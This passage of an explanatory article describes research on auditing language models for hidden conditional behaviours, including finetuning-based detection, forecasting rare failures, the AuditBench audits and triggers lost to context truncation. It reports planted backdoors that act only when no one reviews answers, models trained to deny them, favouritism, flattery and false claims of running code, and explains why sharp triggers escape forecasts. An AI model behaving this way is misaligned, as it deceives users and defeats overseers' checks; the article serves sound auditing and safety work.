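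A prompt that triggers the behaviour shows that it is possible, but not that users will ever encounter it. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss cases that do by searching the wrong kinds of prompt.

### Testing how easily a model learns the behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a stated behaviour without looking for a prompt. They briefly train the model on obvious examples of the behaviour, but update only a small random share of the adjustable weights. If the model already behaves that way under some condition, it should need less training to do so everywhere. Their score is

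R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share p of the weights, and e(1) is the same measure after training all of them. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. Shares between 3% and 25% usually worked best.

They first planted five behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but training 5% of the weights did so for all five behaviours.

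They then tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and a Qwen3.6 model sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. With 5% of the weights trained, Qwen scored 0.64 for false claims about code, and zero for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had likewise found prompts that produced the false claims, but none that produced the outbursts or drug recommendations.

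However, some behaviours may be easier for any model to learn. A false claim about code looks much like an ordinary helpful answer, whereas safety training discourages recommending drugs. The Gemma result is more convincing because Kane and colleagues compared the same behaviour across models. Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the weights to show as much distress as it did after full training, while an OLMo model and another Qwen model fell well short at those levels. A developer still has to name the behaviour first, and the test doesn't reveal when it will appear. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare the test with other methods in a realistic audit.

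### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

Another approach is to estimate how bad a behaviour could get in use, rather than search for the exact prompt that causes it. Jones and colleagues do this by extrapolating from the worst queries in a small sample. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability.

They convert each probability p into a score,

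ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b.

Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b come from the fit. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger n. This is the same as assuming that

−log p(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

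As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁹. The exponent has shrunk by a tenth, from 10 to 9 in size. If it shrinks by another tenth each time queries become ten times rarer, the forecast probability is about 10⁻⁸·¹ for one query in 10,000 and about 10⁻⁵·⁹, or roughly one in 800,000, for one query in 10 million.

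In the main misuse tests, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In another test, the researchers forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

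The forecast fails for a sharp trigger because the probabilities jump. Suppose that one query in 10 million contains a trigger that always works. That query's true probability is 1, but the line predicts about one in 800,000. A sample of 1,000 queries has only a one-in-10,000 chance of including the trigger, and without it the ten highest scores are exactly what they would be in a model with no backdoor. Fitting a better curve would not help, because a sample without the trigger contains no information about the jump.

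The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. An attacker who sends a secret string breaks that assumption too. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the sources differ, and their largest forecasts covered only about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample.

Accidental behaviour may be easier to forecast than planted behaviour. People who plant a backdoor often train the model to behave normally on nearly identical prompts without the trigger, which makes the behaviour switch on more sharply. Nobody does this for accidental behaviour, so prompts similar to the trigger are more likely to produce some of it. This is only a hope, because Jones and colleagues did not measure how sharply accidental behaviours switch on.

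### Automated audits

An auditor may also have to investigate a model without knowing which behaviour to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version and trained the model not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in many answers, while others were conditional, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

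The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the success rate with different tools.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
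| Chat, plus many answers with forced opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model prepared a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. Steering for honesty made the results worse because the targets often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

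The auditor rarely detected the target's favouritism towards Anthropic by chatting with it. But when the target wrote user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how the target treated people from different laboratories. The auditor detected the favouritism this way in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. The second version leaked this clue in the user messages it wrote, even though the researchers had planted the behaviour by training only on the assistant's side of the conversations. Microsoft's scanner relies on the same kind of leak.

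The tools' average success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These figures don't measure how well the agent would find accidental behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer signs than one that develops more gradually. They also note that the agent may uncover problems that the original Llama model already had. The scoring gives no credit for these, although they are what a developer would want to know about. Because every target had a planted behaviour, the test also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

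Some audits depend on what a model reports about itself. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a judge model in its audits and tells the judge that many planted behaviours appear only in particular tasks and can't show up in answers to general questions. The judge therefore has to rely mainly on the target model's descriptions of itself. A model might have no useful description of a condition that arose by accident.

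### Triggers that never reach the model

A test can also miss conditional behaviour because the model never receives the trigger. In an AI agent, other software prepares the text that the model reads, and it may delete old messages, shorten documents or summarise earlier parts of a conversation to stay within a length limit. If this removes the trigger, the model behaves normally and the tester may record a pass.

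An experiment in July 2026 measured how often this happens, using harmless marker strings instead of triggers. It covered about 916,000 trials, half of them controls without a marker. When the software cut the oldest text, markers at the start survived 21% of the time and those at the end 94%. When it cut the end of the text instead, markers in an agent's tool results almost always disappeared.

The length limits were between 512 and 2,048 tokens. Current models have far higher limits, so losses would be less common in short sessions, but long agent sessions can still exceed them. A summary may remove an exact string but keep a date or topic, so the effect depends on the type of trigger.

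If a trigger works on 90% of the prompts that contain it, but only 21% of the prompts still contain it when they reach the model, the measured attack success rate will be about 19%. The model might then behave much worse in a product whose software keeps more of the conversation. Testers can avoid this error by recording the final tokens the model receives and excluding trials in which the trigger is missing.
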